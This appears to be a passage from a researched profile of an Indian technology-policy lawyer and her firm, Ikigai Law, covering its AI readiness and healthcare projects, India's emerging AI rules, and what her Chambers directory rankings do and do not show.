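Ikigai Law has since worked with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) on a national assessment of India's readiness for AI. UNESCO led the project with the government's IndiaAI Mission, and Ikigai Law was the implementing partner. They held five consultations in four cities, according to a government press release (PIB, 2025), with more than 650 participants by the firm's count. UNESCO and MeitY launched the report in February 2026 alongside an international AI summit in India (UN India, *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*).

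Ikigai Law worked with the University of Melbourne and NALSAR, where Chaudhari studied, on Project BUILD, a two-year project on AI in healthcare supported by an Australian government grant. The three institutions took Australian specialists to India and Indian specialists to Australia, then wrote a memorandum for officials and a toolkit for developers. Ikigai Law's *Project BUILD* (2026) sets out the main recommendations. Developers should involve patients and health workers throughout a system's design and use, and governments should make it easier to share medical data ethically. Regulation should depend on risk, so a tool that supports patients should get less scrutiny than one used in mental health. The firm names three of its lawyers on the project team, Pol, Shambhavi Ravishankar and Nirmal Bhansali, but not Chaudhari.

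Pol also publicly represented another project, a Meta-supported study of how AI could serve people whom technology often leaves out. Ikigai Law's *Launching Inclusive By Design* (2026) reports that such projects often stall because of funding, slow government purchasing and poor data, and that products for India need to work in local languages from the start. Pol moderated the panel on the study at the February summit, according to Digital Watch's *Leveraging AI4All*. This is some evidence that Pol now runs at least the AI part of the firm's policy work.

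That work will probably increase. India has no general AI law, but since 20 February 2026 online platforms have had specific duties over deepfakes and other realistic AI-generated material, according to *AI laws and regulation in India* by the law firm CMS. In June, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country needed a new law for AI, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). The government has since said it will next hold discussions with interested groups and work on a draft, IAPP reports, but the form and scope of any new rules are still open.

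### Directory rankings

Chambers ranks lawyers in numbered bands, with Band 1 the highest. Its Asia-Pacific Guide 2025 puts Chaudhari in Band 3 for technology and telecommunications in India, and Rastogi and the firm as a whole in Band 2. An undated profile puts her in Band 5 and Rastogi in Band 3. The profile is probably older, because it uses the category "Technology, Media, Telecoms", which the 2025 guide had replaced.

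She seems to have moved up two bands, but some of the rise may come from the new category, which drops "media" from its name and may compare her with a different group of lawyers. Rastogi also went up a band. The two rankings are therefore weak evidence of how much her own standing improved.

A ranking shows that clients and other lawyers know her work and are willing to recommend it. But firms choose which matters and clients to put forward, so researchers are unlikely to hear much from dissatisfied clients. Rankings are also a poor way to compare her with lawyers whose firms put less effort into directories. And they are weak evidence of results, which are especially hard to judge in policy work because a ministry may change a draft for reasons unrelated to any one submission.

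Client comments are more informative than her Chambers band. One client told Chambers that she understood the nuances of India's policy environment. Another praised her for combining management, consulting and technical skills. Lawyers are not usually praised for that mix, but it is a fair description of what policy clients pay for.
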